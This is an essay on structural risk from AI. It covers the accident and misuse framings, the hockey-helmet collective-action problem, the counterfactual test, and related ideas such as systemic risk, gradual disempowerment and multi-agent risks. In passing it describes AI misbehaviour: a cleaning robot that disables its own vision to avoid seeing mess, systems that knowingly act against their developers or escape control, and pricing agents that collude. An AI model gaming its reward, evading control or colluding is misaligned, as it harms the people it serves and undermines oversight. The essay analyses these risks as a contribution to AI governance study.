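# Structural risk from AI: externalities, races and responsibility

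## Accident and misuse, the two usual descriptions of AI risk

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that comes from the incentives and conditions under which people build and use the technology, and that would largely remain if any one of those people behaved differently. Climate change is the usual comparison. People burn coal and oil for heat, light and transport, and this warms the climate even though the fuels work as expected and nobody intends the damage. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, opens with this case because a search for faulty technology and malicious people would miss it.

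Researchers and officials usually sort the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend, and misuse, in which people deliberately use a system to cause harm. Each description has its own research literature and works well for the risks it covers.

### What the two words cover

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known account of accident risk, defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems. In such an accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely stated, and the system produces harmful results that the designer did not expect.

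*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example and sorts the robot's failures by where in the design they begin. First, the designer may give the robot the wrong objective. The robot might knock over a vase because that route is quicker and its instructions don't mention vases, or disable its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Second, the objective may be right but hard to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can ask the owners only occasionally. Third, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong. The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or bring habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. The paper draws five research problems from these cases that people could start experimenting on at once. This was much of its purpose, because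 public debate at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios led to imprecise speculation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current general-purpose AI. When a programmer asks for working software and gets code with a security hole, that is an accident in this sense.

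The same report's examples of misuse include voice cloning, which fraudsters use to imitate an executive or a relative and talk the victim into transferring money. The software works properly, and the harm comes from the person using it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published the first broad survey of this kind of danger, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They counted as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they distinguished their subject from the safety literature, which dealt with unintended harm. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) narrowed misuse to "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledged that people disagree about what is harmful, so they considered only cases that large parts of society would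 condemn.

Brundage and colleagues also excluded threats that arise between actors who mean no harm. They named two: a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. They called such threats real, important and urgent, but left them for others to study. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the report, took up the subject a year later with Remco Zwetsloot in the article that introduced the structural view.

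The division between accident and misuse helped specialists by giving each of two groups its own question. People worried about misuse began to discuss whether researchers should review dangerous findings before publishing them, while people worried about accidents worked on making systems easier to interpret and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. The division also corrected a misunderstanding common among newcomers, who tend to picture a villain when they hear that AI might cause a catastrophe. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), where "x-risk" means existential risk, argues that the two terms mislead people about blame. In the comments, Steven Byrnes replied that he needs some way to say that the people who switch on a disastrous system may not have wanted the disaster, since listeners keep assuming they did however often he repeats it.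 Krueger allowed that the distinction was probably a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### One agent, one kind of remedy

The two descriptions also steer people towards particular remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a table that sorts countermeasures by intent. It lists customer checks, stronger security and the disruption of malicious users for intentional harm, and better accountability and analysis of what caused a failure for unintentional harm. The first group is aimed at people who need to be stopped, and the second mostly at people who should have built the system better.

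In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticize both views for concentrating on the last step before the harm, and on a single agent at that step. People who think in terms of misuse ask how to change a malicious individual's motives or access, while those who think in terms of accidents want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer.

This description is a little unfair to the misuse literature. Anderljung and Hazell trace a harmful act along a "misuse chain", from the capabilities an offender needs, through the act and the spread of its effects, to the response afterwards. Their remedies reach back to the early stages of the chain. A developer can remove sexual images from an image generator's training data, a cloud company can vet the customers who rent its computers, and a government can control the sale of chemicals needed to turn a recipe into a toxin. Yet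 each of these measures works by stopping an offender from harming a victim, so none of them helps when there is no offender. The five problems of Amodei and colleagues have a similar limit. Their definition of an accident includes carelessness about the learning process, and they offer a careful designer a great deal of help, but a designer who skips a known precaution because a rival will launch first needs a different kind of help.

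Industry still plans for AI risk according to intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the defences differ. In misuse, the user is the adversary, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. The paper splits what older writers called accidents into misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and mistakes, in which the system does not know that harm will follow. For example, a system running a power grid might cause a blackout by overloading a line that needed maintenance. The paper leaves a fourth group, structural risks,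 out of scope because they often call for new norms or institutions and a developer can do much less about them. That is sensible for a technical paper, but it leaves nobody responsible for structural risks, at least inside the company.

### Agency and structure

Social scientists have long distinguished agency from structure. Agency is what one actor chooses, such as whether a driver speeds or an engineer runs one more test. Structure, which the accident and misuse descriptions leave out, is the set of conditions and incentives that shape everyone's choices, such as the layout of the road, the deadline, the pay scheme and what competitors are doing.

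One way to tell whether agency or structure matters more in a given case is to ask whether the danger would have gone away if one actor had behaved differently. If a fraudster with a rare skill gives up fraud, some victims keep their money, so agency explains the harm well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that in many situations the risk would hardly change, because whoever replaced the actor would face the same pressures and probably do much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set the snow off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that many different hikers might start the slide, so a policy aimed at hikers has to stop every one of them.

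A structural view of AI risk adds a further set of causes without denying the immediate ones. For example, an engineer working under a deadline can also be careless.

### Why hockey players skated without helmets

People, unlike snow, make choices, so an account of structure has to explain how sensible people, each free to act otherwise, end up with something they dislike. This is a standard subject of game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as the study of how rational players interact to produce outcomes that none of them may have intended.

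The economist Thomas Schelling began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with a head injury to Teddy Green, an ice hockey player for the Boston Bruins, and *Newsweek*'s 1969 coverage of it. Everyone knew that playing without a helmet was dangerous. One player told the magazine that it was foolish, but that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. Another, Don Awrey, was so shaken by the sight of Green that he said he would start wearing one whatever people thought. Schelling noted that Boston television viewers could see Awrey still playing without one.

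A player without a helmet sees and hears slightly better and looks tougher. Suppose that a team without helmets gains 3 against a team with them, that the team with helmets loses 3, and that neither has this advantage when both make the same choice. Suppose also that a team gains 2 from the protection of wearing helmets. Team A's results are shown below, and Team B's are the mirror image.

| | Team B wears helmets | Team B goes without |
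|---|---|---|
| **Team A wears helmets** | 2 | −1 |
| **Team A goes without** | 3 | 0 |

Whatever Team B does, Team A gets 1 more by playing without helmets. It gets 3 instead of 2 if Team B wears helmets (left-hand column), and 0 instead of −1 if Team B doesn't (right-hand column). The same holds for Team B, so both teams play without helmets and get 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. If one team put its helmets back on, it would drop from 0 to −1. Each team would get 2 if both wore helmets, but that is not an equilibrium, because either team could then get 3 by taking its helmets off.

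The example is also a collective-action problem, a situation in which each actor's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. A Nash equilibrium need not be a collective-action problem. When two people meet on a narrow path and both keep to the right, they are in a Nash equilibrium too, but no other outcome would be better for either of them. The problem in hockey comes from the sizes of the effects. When a team takes off its helmets, it gains 1 and its rival loses 3, so when both do it, both lose. If protection were worth 4 instead of 2, a team would do better with helmets on whatever its rival did, and the problem would disappear even if the competition were as fierce as before. Rivalry therefore produces the problem only when the advantage of playing without helmets is worth more than the safety given up.

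The table leaves out some of the real players' motives. *Newsweek* put vanity first among them, and some players feared ridicule. The table's numbers are also invented, but the result requires only a ranking of the four outcomes. EconPort, a teaching site for economics, builds the same case from such a ranking, since no player could put figures on the outcomes.

With more than two actors, it also matters how many must hold back together to gain from it even if nobody else does. Schelling called the smallest such number *k*. If *k* equals the total number of actors, only a complete agreement is worth signing. If it is smaller, a partial group can benefit, although those who stay outside benefit more and the members will resent them for it. In some cases no group is large enough. Schelling gave the example of whaling, where once enough ships hunt without limit, the ships that respect a quota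 gain nothing by it, however many they are.

In secret ballots, hockey players almost always favour a rule that makes helmets compulsory, according to a column on Schelling's work in the Taipei Times (2005), though an observer who watched them skate without helmets would conclude that they cared little about head injuries. What people do under competition is poor evidence of what they would choose together. Appeals to the players' good sense about their own safety could achieve little, because they already had it. The National Hockey League finally required helmets for all players who entered the league from the 1979–80 season on, and the last player without one retired after the 1996–97 season.

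Companies and governments that build AI may or may not be in the same position as the hockey players. To find out, we need to know what makes a risk structural, given that most real cases also involve someone's mistake or malice. We also need to know how incentives can turn the reasonable decisions of separate organisations into a harm that none of them wanted, and how often this happens. If it does happen, it is far from obvious whether anyone has to answer for the harm.

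## What structural risk means

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to descriptions that stop at the last step before a harm because people who look only at that step tend to propose remedies that act there. Examples include ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishments to deter the next offender. Such measures can help, but the causes of a harm may go back years, which gives people many earlier chances to prevent it.

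Zwetsloot and Dafoe then argued that a technology can add causes to the chain long before anyone does anything wrong, by changing the situation in which people make decisions. A new weapon may make preparations for defence look like preparations for attack. A government that can't tell its neighbour's defences from an invasion force has a reason to arm itself even if the neighbour is peaceful, and the neighbour then has a reason to do the same. The makers of a new product may have to choose between safety and performance, or may come to believe that whoever comes first will take the whole market. All of this can happen even if the technology works and nobody is malicious or incompetent.

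Circumstances also affect technology, since people who are already in competition build and use their machines differently from people who are not. A structural view of AI therefore has to cover both how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect what people do with AI.

### AI's effect on structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, analysts had worked out the first of these effects most clearly for nuclear weapons. A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate, so it needs weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines that an enemy can't find. AI might help the enemy find the submarines by collecting and processing data faster. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its missiles is under pressure to escalate before that happens, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have helped cause any war that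 followed, even if the war itself involved no AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. Even if the technology did not work as feared, a government that believed its submarines had become visible would face the same pressure.

Cyber operations raise a similar problem. A state that expects a cyberattack has a reason to break into its rivals' networks first, if only to see what they are planning. Rivals who discover the intruder can't easily tell whether it came to spy or to do damage. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, waiting becomes more dangerous and the pressure to break in early grows. But AI may not favor attackers, since defenders can use it too, and Shah and colleagues propose using it to repair software weaknesses quickly.

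The economic examples do not involve enemies. AI may bring increasing returns to scale, which means that a company that doubles its inputs more than doubles its output. For example, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests that AI might make it easier to coordinate work inside a large company. Bigger companies can then undercut smaller ones, and the market drifts towards monopoly even though each customer has only bought the cheaper product. AI also makes personal data easier to collect and sell, so surveillance becomes profitable for more businesses and people have less privacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that people can also cause some of these outcomes on purpose. A government may erode privacy to watch its opponents.

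### Structure's effect on AI

In the other direction, market or military pressure makes an unsafe choice attractive to people who may fully understand the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's commercial example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which they attribute partly to pressure on the engineers to make the car look good. Some experts expect the same pressure on the makers of general-purpose AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on the judgements of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a separate risk. One anonymous participant predicted that market forces would push companies to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was likely. This is one expert's forecast and is not evidence of what companies currently do.

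As an example of military rivalry, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. He knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents, but expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". More research on the accidents would probably not have changed his mind, because he already accepted that they could happen and his decision depended on what the adversaries did.

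Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can relieve such pressure by binding all the competitors at once. A company loses much less by running a safety test if its rivals must run it too. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the main domestic obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. That may be too hopeful. Another participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held that race dynamics also lead companies to lobby more for deregulation. If so, competition weakens the institutions that are supposed to restrain it.

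No authority can impose a rule on every country. Governments would have to agree on the problem and where to draw the line, find technical means of checking compliance, and be able to punish violations credibly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim that meeting these conditions would guarantee success, but they point out that states have sometimes managed to cooperate this way, as in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

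The two directions of influence can also reinforce each other. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) calls them antecedent AI system causes and antecedent structural causes, and adds a third category for harmful feedback loops. His historical example is unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Before the First World War all sides considered it unthinkable, but once one side had used it the others followed. The new capability changed the rivalry, which in turn changed how navies were willing to use the capability. Kilian admits that classifying such a loop by its first cause is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

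### What happens if one actor behaves differently

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a counterfactual test to separate structure from agency. They ask whether the risk would stay much the same if one agent behaved differently.

Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, turned this into a definition in 2025. They define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have averted just by making one person act differently, or by correcting the aims or safeguards of one AI system. The mention of AI systems is new, and it matters if AI systems increasingly deal with one another directly. The paper also sums up structural risks as harms for which no single agent is at fault, which is a different criterion. If a company releases a dangerous product that its rival would have released a week later anyway, holding back would have changed little, but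 the company could still be at fault.

The avalanche example in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article shows how the test works and why its result is a matter of degree. Suppose each hiker who crosses a slope has a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche, independently of the others. The table compares two ways of reducing the risk: persuading one hiker to stay home, and making the slope gentler so that each hiker's chance falls to 5%. All the numbers are invented.

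| Hikers | Risk on the steep slope | If one hiker stays at home | If the slope is gentler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 86% | 64% |

With one hiker, persuading that hiker removes the whole risk and works better than any change to the slope. With two, persuading one of them and making the slope gentler work about equally well. With twenty, persuading one hiker does almost nothing, while the gentler slope cuts the risk by about a quarter. The slope and the hikers' habits are the same in every row, so the risk becomes more structural only because more people can set it off, and the change is gradual.

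A lone terrorist belongs in the top row. Suppose only one person, a biologist with rare training, has both the skill and the wish to release a pathogen. If the police arrest the biologist, the danger is over. But Shah and colleagues warn that AI could greatly enlarge the pool of people able to do severe harm. If hundreds of angry people could carry out the same attack with a chatbot's help, each arrest would achieve less, and the risk would move down the table even though each attacker was as malicious as before.

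Unlike hikers, AI developers watch each other for a commercial advantage. Suppose a market has only two developers, and each releases its systems after too little testing because it fears losing customers to the other. One then decides to test for three more months. If its rival keeps to its schedule and takes over the customers, people use the rival's undertested system instead, and the overall risk hardly falls. If the rival becomes less worried about losing customers and slows down too, the risk may fall by more than the first developer's own share of it.

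In the second case one company's decision removes most of the danger, so the danger fails the counterfactual test even though competition caused it. This makes the test hard to use as a definition of structural risk, because a race between two rivals is the standard example. Suppose the company replaced its chief executive and the successor, with the same investors and the same rival, also rushed the testing. The incentives, rather than the person in charge, would then explain the choice, even though a different choice would have done a great deal of good. To judge whether a risk is structural, we can ask whether incentives explain the company's choice or whether a different choice would have left most of the danger in place. The two questions usually have the same answer in a market of fifty developers, but they can have different answers when there are only two.

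### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as their historical example. According to a prominent interpretation, European armies depended on interlocking railway timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that were mostly trying to defend themselves therefore ended up in a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered.

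Documents from the time show this pressure. On 29 July 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, sent the chancellor a memorandum, available in English as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. He warned that Germany's neighbours were already preparing and would soon be able to mobilise faster, so the military situation was getting worse by the day. If the chancellor believed this, he had a reason to act quickly even if he was cautious.

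Three days later the Kaiser asked whether the army could turn east, against Russia, instead of west. According to *Railroads During Mobilization*, an account of the German railways in 1914, Moltke answered that changing the deployment would only produce an unorganised mass of armed men in the east. The same account holds that the Kaiser and the chancellor lost control once the timetable was running. If so, this was a very strong form of structure, because a head of state could not change his own army's direction.

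But Moltke may have been wrong. The military historian Peter Tsouras relates that Staab, a German railway chief, learned of this exchange only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. In 1925 Staab published a book to show that he could have moved a million troops to the east in ten days. He had a reputation to defend, so his figure deserves some caution. If he was right, though, Moltke's answer on 1 August mattered a great deal.

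Sources disagree about whether it would have prevented the wider war. Tsouras stresses that France did not want to fight and had withdrawn its troops ten kilometres from the German border, while *Railroads During Mobilization* argues that the alliances made a war limited to the east impossible anyway. This disagreement matters because the test depends on what would have happened if one person had acted differently.

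The answer also depends on the date we consider. The German General Staff dropped its plan for an eastern deployment in April 1913. If it had kept the plan up to date, Moltke could have offered it to the Kaiser in August 1914. A decision made by a few officers the year before had come to constrain everyone. And few historians now accept that Europe slid into war with no government to blame. Many stress earlier crises, some of which Germany provoked.

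So even with a century of research, the test gives no agreed result for 1914. Someone who applies it to AI has to guess how today's companies and governments would respond to something that hasn't happened. The guess can still be useful, as long as it is clear which harm it concerns, whose behaviour changes and when.

### A perspective or a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented structure as a perspective that should complement the accident and misuse perspectives. But by the end of their article, they were also writing about "structural risks" as if these were a separate group of dangers. Other people then used the phrase to mean somewhat different things.

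Sam Clarke, a researcher in AI governance, wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone after getting confused about which risks counted as structural. Drawing on a talk by Zwetsloot, they argued that structural risk is mainly a perspective for examining how incentives make harmful actions more likely, even among competent and well-intentioned people. Any risk can be examined this way, so there is no fixed list of structural risks. A terrorist attack, for instance, is misuse, but one can still ask what incentives made the means of carrying it out available to the terrorist.

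Clarke and Whittlestone found two groups of risks that the perspective helps reveal, matching the two directions of influence. They called one "AI risks with structural causes". Besides the Uber crash, it includes researchers publishing a language model because their careers reward publication, and other people then using it to produce misinformation. It also includes scenarios in which companies and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind, until people no longer control what happens.

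The other group consists of "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause. In the nuclear example, the weapons themselves need not contain any AI. Clarke and Whittlestone also mention that AI could speed up research in dangerous fields such as biotechnology, and that people who want to do harm could then get hold of the results. They add that AI could make misinformation cheaper to produce, leaving the public unable to agree on the facts in an emergency.

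Both groups overlap with the older labels, accident and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone consider the engineers at Uber partly incompetent, and the people who spread misinformation mean harm. But the gradual handover of control, the nuclear scenario, and the growth of surveillance and monopolies can all happen without malice or incompetence. These last cases are hard to classify as either accident or misuse, which is probably the best argument for having a name for them.

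Clarke and Whittlestone allowed that "structural" could be a category, defined as the set of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as anyone using it that way said so and accepted vague borders. Shah and colleagues do roughly this when they group risks by the defences needed, although structural risks seldom share a defence with one another. They say their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps, and they expect many real cases to be mixtures.

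Setting aside one group of risks doesn't remove structural causes from the groups that remain. The same paper warns that competitive pressure could start a race to the bottom on safety unless developers agree on common standards. Such a race would weaken the protections against misuse and misalignment that the paper describes. Even if a developer leaves structural risks to others, its own engineers still face that competitive pressure.

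Kilian goes furthest towards treating structural risk as a category, but his category is so broad that it excludes little. He calls structural risks distinct from accidents and misuse, yet he also finds structural causes beneath most AI risks. The category covers races between countries and the effects of social media, and his examples also include someone using an AI system to design a biological weapon, which most people would call misuse.

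### How much of the risk is structural

Krueger made the boldest claim about the size of the category, writing that "the large majority of AI x-risk" is structural and comparing it with climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, ignoring the harm to others, because he thinks this happens by default when an unregulated technology can harm outsiders. He also observed that even the stories told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning about uncontrollable superintelligent machines, are full of races and of teams that find excuses for cutting corners. Krueger added that a structural risk may still involve an AI system that escapes control.

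He didn't define structural risk, and whether he is right depends on the definition. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in only four ways, all equally likely. The share of the risk that is structural then differs under each of three definitions that people might have in mind.

| Imagined catastrophe | Incentives played some part | Incentives were the main cause | Neither accident nor misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
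| A company skips a safety test to beat a rival, and its system causes a disaster | Yes | Yes | No |
| An extremist builds a weapon with a model that researchers published to advance their careers | Yes | No | No |
| Two states go to war because AI has made their missiles easier to find | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A careful laboratory without rivals overlooks a flaw | No | No | No |
| **Structural share** | **75%** | **50%** | **25%** |

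Two people could agree on everything in the first column and still report shares of 75% and 25%. The middle definition is also hard to apply because "main cause" has no obvious measure. The disaster in the first row needed both a rival and a manager willing to skip the test, so one person can blame all of it on competition and another can blame all of it on carelessness. Their shares would add up to 200%.

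This is why Clarke and Whittlestone hold that a figure for the structural share makes no sense until someone defines the category. Kilian nevertheless cites Clarke and Krueger as holding that most AI risks are inherently structural. Clarke and Whittlestone prefer to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. That question is hard too, but it doesn't require dividing the blame, and the answer would help a government decide where to spend money.

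Krueger's claim is easy to accept on the broadest definition, since it is difficult to imagine a large company building powerful AI without commercial incentives playing some part. But the claim is then rather weak, because commercial incentives also play some part in most industrial disasters. It is much stronger if he meant that most of the danger would remain no matter which single developer changed its behaviour, but in his post he supports this with an expectation about how companies behave rather than with evidence. In the comments he defended the more modest position that even readers who think pure accidents are more likely should find the structural story plausible enough to worry about.

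Krueger had also commented on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, objecting to its use of the word "accident" for the Uber crash but praising its two groups and hoping others would adopt them. Clarke replied that the terminology now seemed mostly to add confusing abstraction. In Clarke's view, things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all together, and it was enough to keep all three in mind. One could call a risk structural when it was mostly due to incentives, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" meant and what anyone gained by using the label.

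Clarke's doubt is a good reason not to spend much time classifying risks. But the counterfactual test is still useful, because bad incentives and structural causes are not quite the same thing. A company that pays its engineers a bonus for every early launch has created a bad incentive, but its board can abolish the bonus. If the company launches early because its competitors do, the board can change only its own schedule, and may lose customers by delaying without making anyone safer.

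## How structural risk differs from systemic risk and other close terms

A bank's board can be in the same position as the board of an AI company whose rivals launch early. Suppose twenty banks own the same shares and let an AI model trade them. The model sells a bank's holding once the price has fallen 5% in a day, a rule that has limited losses in the past. Each bank's sale pushes the price down by another percentage point. A 5% fall would become 6% if only one bank used the model, but it becomes 25% because all twenty do.

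The risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test. Nobody misused the model, and every copy did what its owner wanted. A single bank that stopped using the model would only reduce the fall to 24%, and it would also lose clients to the other nineteen if the model earns more than human traders on ordinary days.

The crash may not be structural if one company supplies the model to all twenty banks. That company could set the banks' selling points two percentage points apart, so that the first sale would lower the price to 6% below its starting point without triggering another. Shah and colleagues' definition excludes harms that changing one system's safety controls would have prevented, so this crash would not count. It would count if the banks had each built a similar model, or if they would drop a supplier whose more cautious version earned them less.

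Several other terms also seem to fit the banks, and writers on AI sometimes use them as synonyms for structural risk.

### Systemic risk in finance and in EU law

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one institution or in one market spreads until the whole financial system stops working properly. The twenty banks create this danger because each sale lowers the value of what the others still hold.

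Systemic risk in this sense is about how losses spread, while structural risk is about why people are exposed to them. Either can occur without the other. If one trader's fraud ruins a large bank, and the bank's unpaid debts then ruin its lenders, the risk was systemic but not structural, because stopping one person would have prevented the collapse. The hockey players who skated without helmets faced a structural risk, but one player's head injury did not lead to another's.

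The remedies differ too. A central bank can stop a crash from spreading by lending to the banks in trouble. But that lending wouldn't remove the banks' reasons for using the same model, and it might strengthen those reasons if the banks expected the central bank to help again.

Writers on AI often use "systemic" more broadly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies it to threats that no single actor intended and that emerge as AI becomes part of society. Its examples include mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and "enfeeblement", in which people lose skills because they leave too much to AI. This usage is close to structural risk, but enfeeblement can happen without competition, as when people stop navigating for themselves simply because a machine does it well.

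*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats "systemic" and "structural" as one label for non-linear risks, where feedback can turn a small disturbance into a very large one. Its example is a tightly optimized supply chain in which a minor disruption brings down the whole network. The banks fit this description, but many structural risks don't. If ten developers each drop the same safety test because the others have, and each dropped test adds the same amount of danger, the total danger grows in proportion to the number of dropped tests.

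The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a legal meaning that has little to do with either of these. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the definition depends on a model's capabilities and reach. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the code of practice for such models lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Most of these would usually count as misuse or accidents. For example, the list covers the risk of one person making a nerve agent with a chatbot's help, even if competitive pressure played no part.

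The banks' crash probably isn't a systemic risk in the EU's sense, because a specialized trading model is not a general-purpose model. Even if the banks used a general-purpose one, the danger would come from twenty banks following the same rule, and a very simple program could follow that rule just as well. Still, the EU's meaning has the practical advantage of pointing to a particular model, and so to a company that regulators can give orders to. With a structural risk, there may be no such company.

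### Harms that build up slowly

Some writers expect the worst damage from AI to take decades. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes the disaster abruptly. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

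Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate end up in larger wars.

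This story involves a good deal of misuse, since somebody chose to attack the power grids. Accumulative risk concerns how harms combine over time, whatever caused each of them, so a long series of unrelated crimes could produce an accumulative catastrophe. A structural risk can instead lead to disaster within hours, for example if a government fears that AI has exposed its missiles and fires them first.

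Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more closely connected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a local health crisis disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most of what it disrupted later recovered. Kasirzadeh also acknowledges that researchers still have to model these feedback effects and check the models against historical data.

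AI trading systems also appear in the 2040 scenario, where they set off what Kasirzadeh calls "cascade failures". A series of crashes that each left the banks weaker could contribute to an accumulative catastrophe, but a single crash from which markets recovered would not be one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that may involve no shock. It starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have reasons to attract workers and please customers, even when no law requires it. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, so they would matter less as customers too. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits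 would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

People could try to stop this by voting for protection, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of their new wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, which would make protection harder to win. In a milder outcome, people grow richer but lose their say over what the economy produces. In a harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford.

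Competition drives much of this process. A company that insists on close human oversight makes slower decisions than its rivals and may lose its market to them, so one company's restraint would achieve little. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a good example of a structural risk, but it is only one outcome of structural causes, which can also lead to wars, monopolies or car crashes. It also differs from Kasirzadeh's collapse because the economy might look healthy throughout. The twenty banks took a small step towards gradual disempowerment when they handed their investment decisions to a model to keep up with one another, and would have done so even if the crash had not happened.

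*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Structural risk does not depend on that assumption, so someone who expects progress to stall next year can dismiss both scenarios and still worry about the pressures that contributed to the Uber crash in 2018.

### Risks between AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) deals with dangers that arise when AI systems interact. It divides them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, two self-driving cars trying to avoid each other might swerve the same way. In conflict, two negotiating programs with opposed goals might carry out threats that leave both owners worse off. In collusion, the pricing programs of rival shops might learn to keep prices high together, which harms the public by reducing competition.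 The report also examines seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including selection pressures, network effects and problems of trust.

Multi-agent risks overlap with structural risk, since Shah and colleagues include AI systems among the parties whose interaction can cause structural harm. But each can occur without the other. If a warehouse's robots block one another in a corridor, the problem is multi-agent but not structural, because the company that owns them all can reprogram them. Two governments may create a structural risk by rushing to develop a weapon because each fears the other, long before either has a working AI system.

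The banks' crash is both. It most resembles miscoordination, because the banks would lose less in total if they spread out their sales. It also involves some conflict, since each bank would like to sell before the others. The number of agents involved is less clear, because twenty copies of one model can act alike without communicating.

### Where classifications put competition

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors treat competition as a separate source of catastrophic AI risk. Their four categories are malicious use, an "AI race", organizational risks and rogue AIs, and they describe the race as an environmental cause, one that lies in the developers' surroundings. A single disaster can belong to several of these categories. For example, a company with poor safety habits might hurry to beat a rival and release a system that escapes its control, which would involve a race, an organizational failure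 and a rogue AI.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), an MIT database, gathers risks from dozens of earlier documents and has an entry for "competitive dynamics". It also sorts causes by whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment, with "other" as an option for each. A race is awkward to code this way because a company that releases a system too early intends the release but not the harm. The coding also doesn't record whether a rival would have done the same a week later, which matters most for the counterfactual test. Grey and Segerie note that many of the repository's more than 1,600 risks don't fit neatly into one category.

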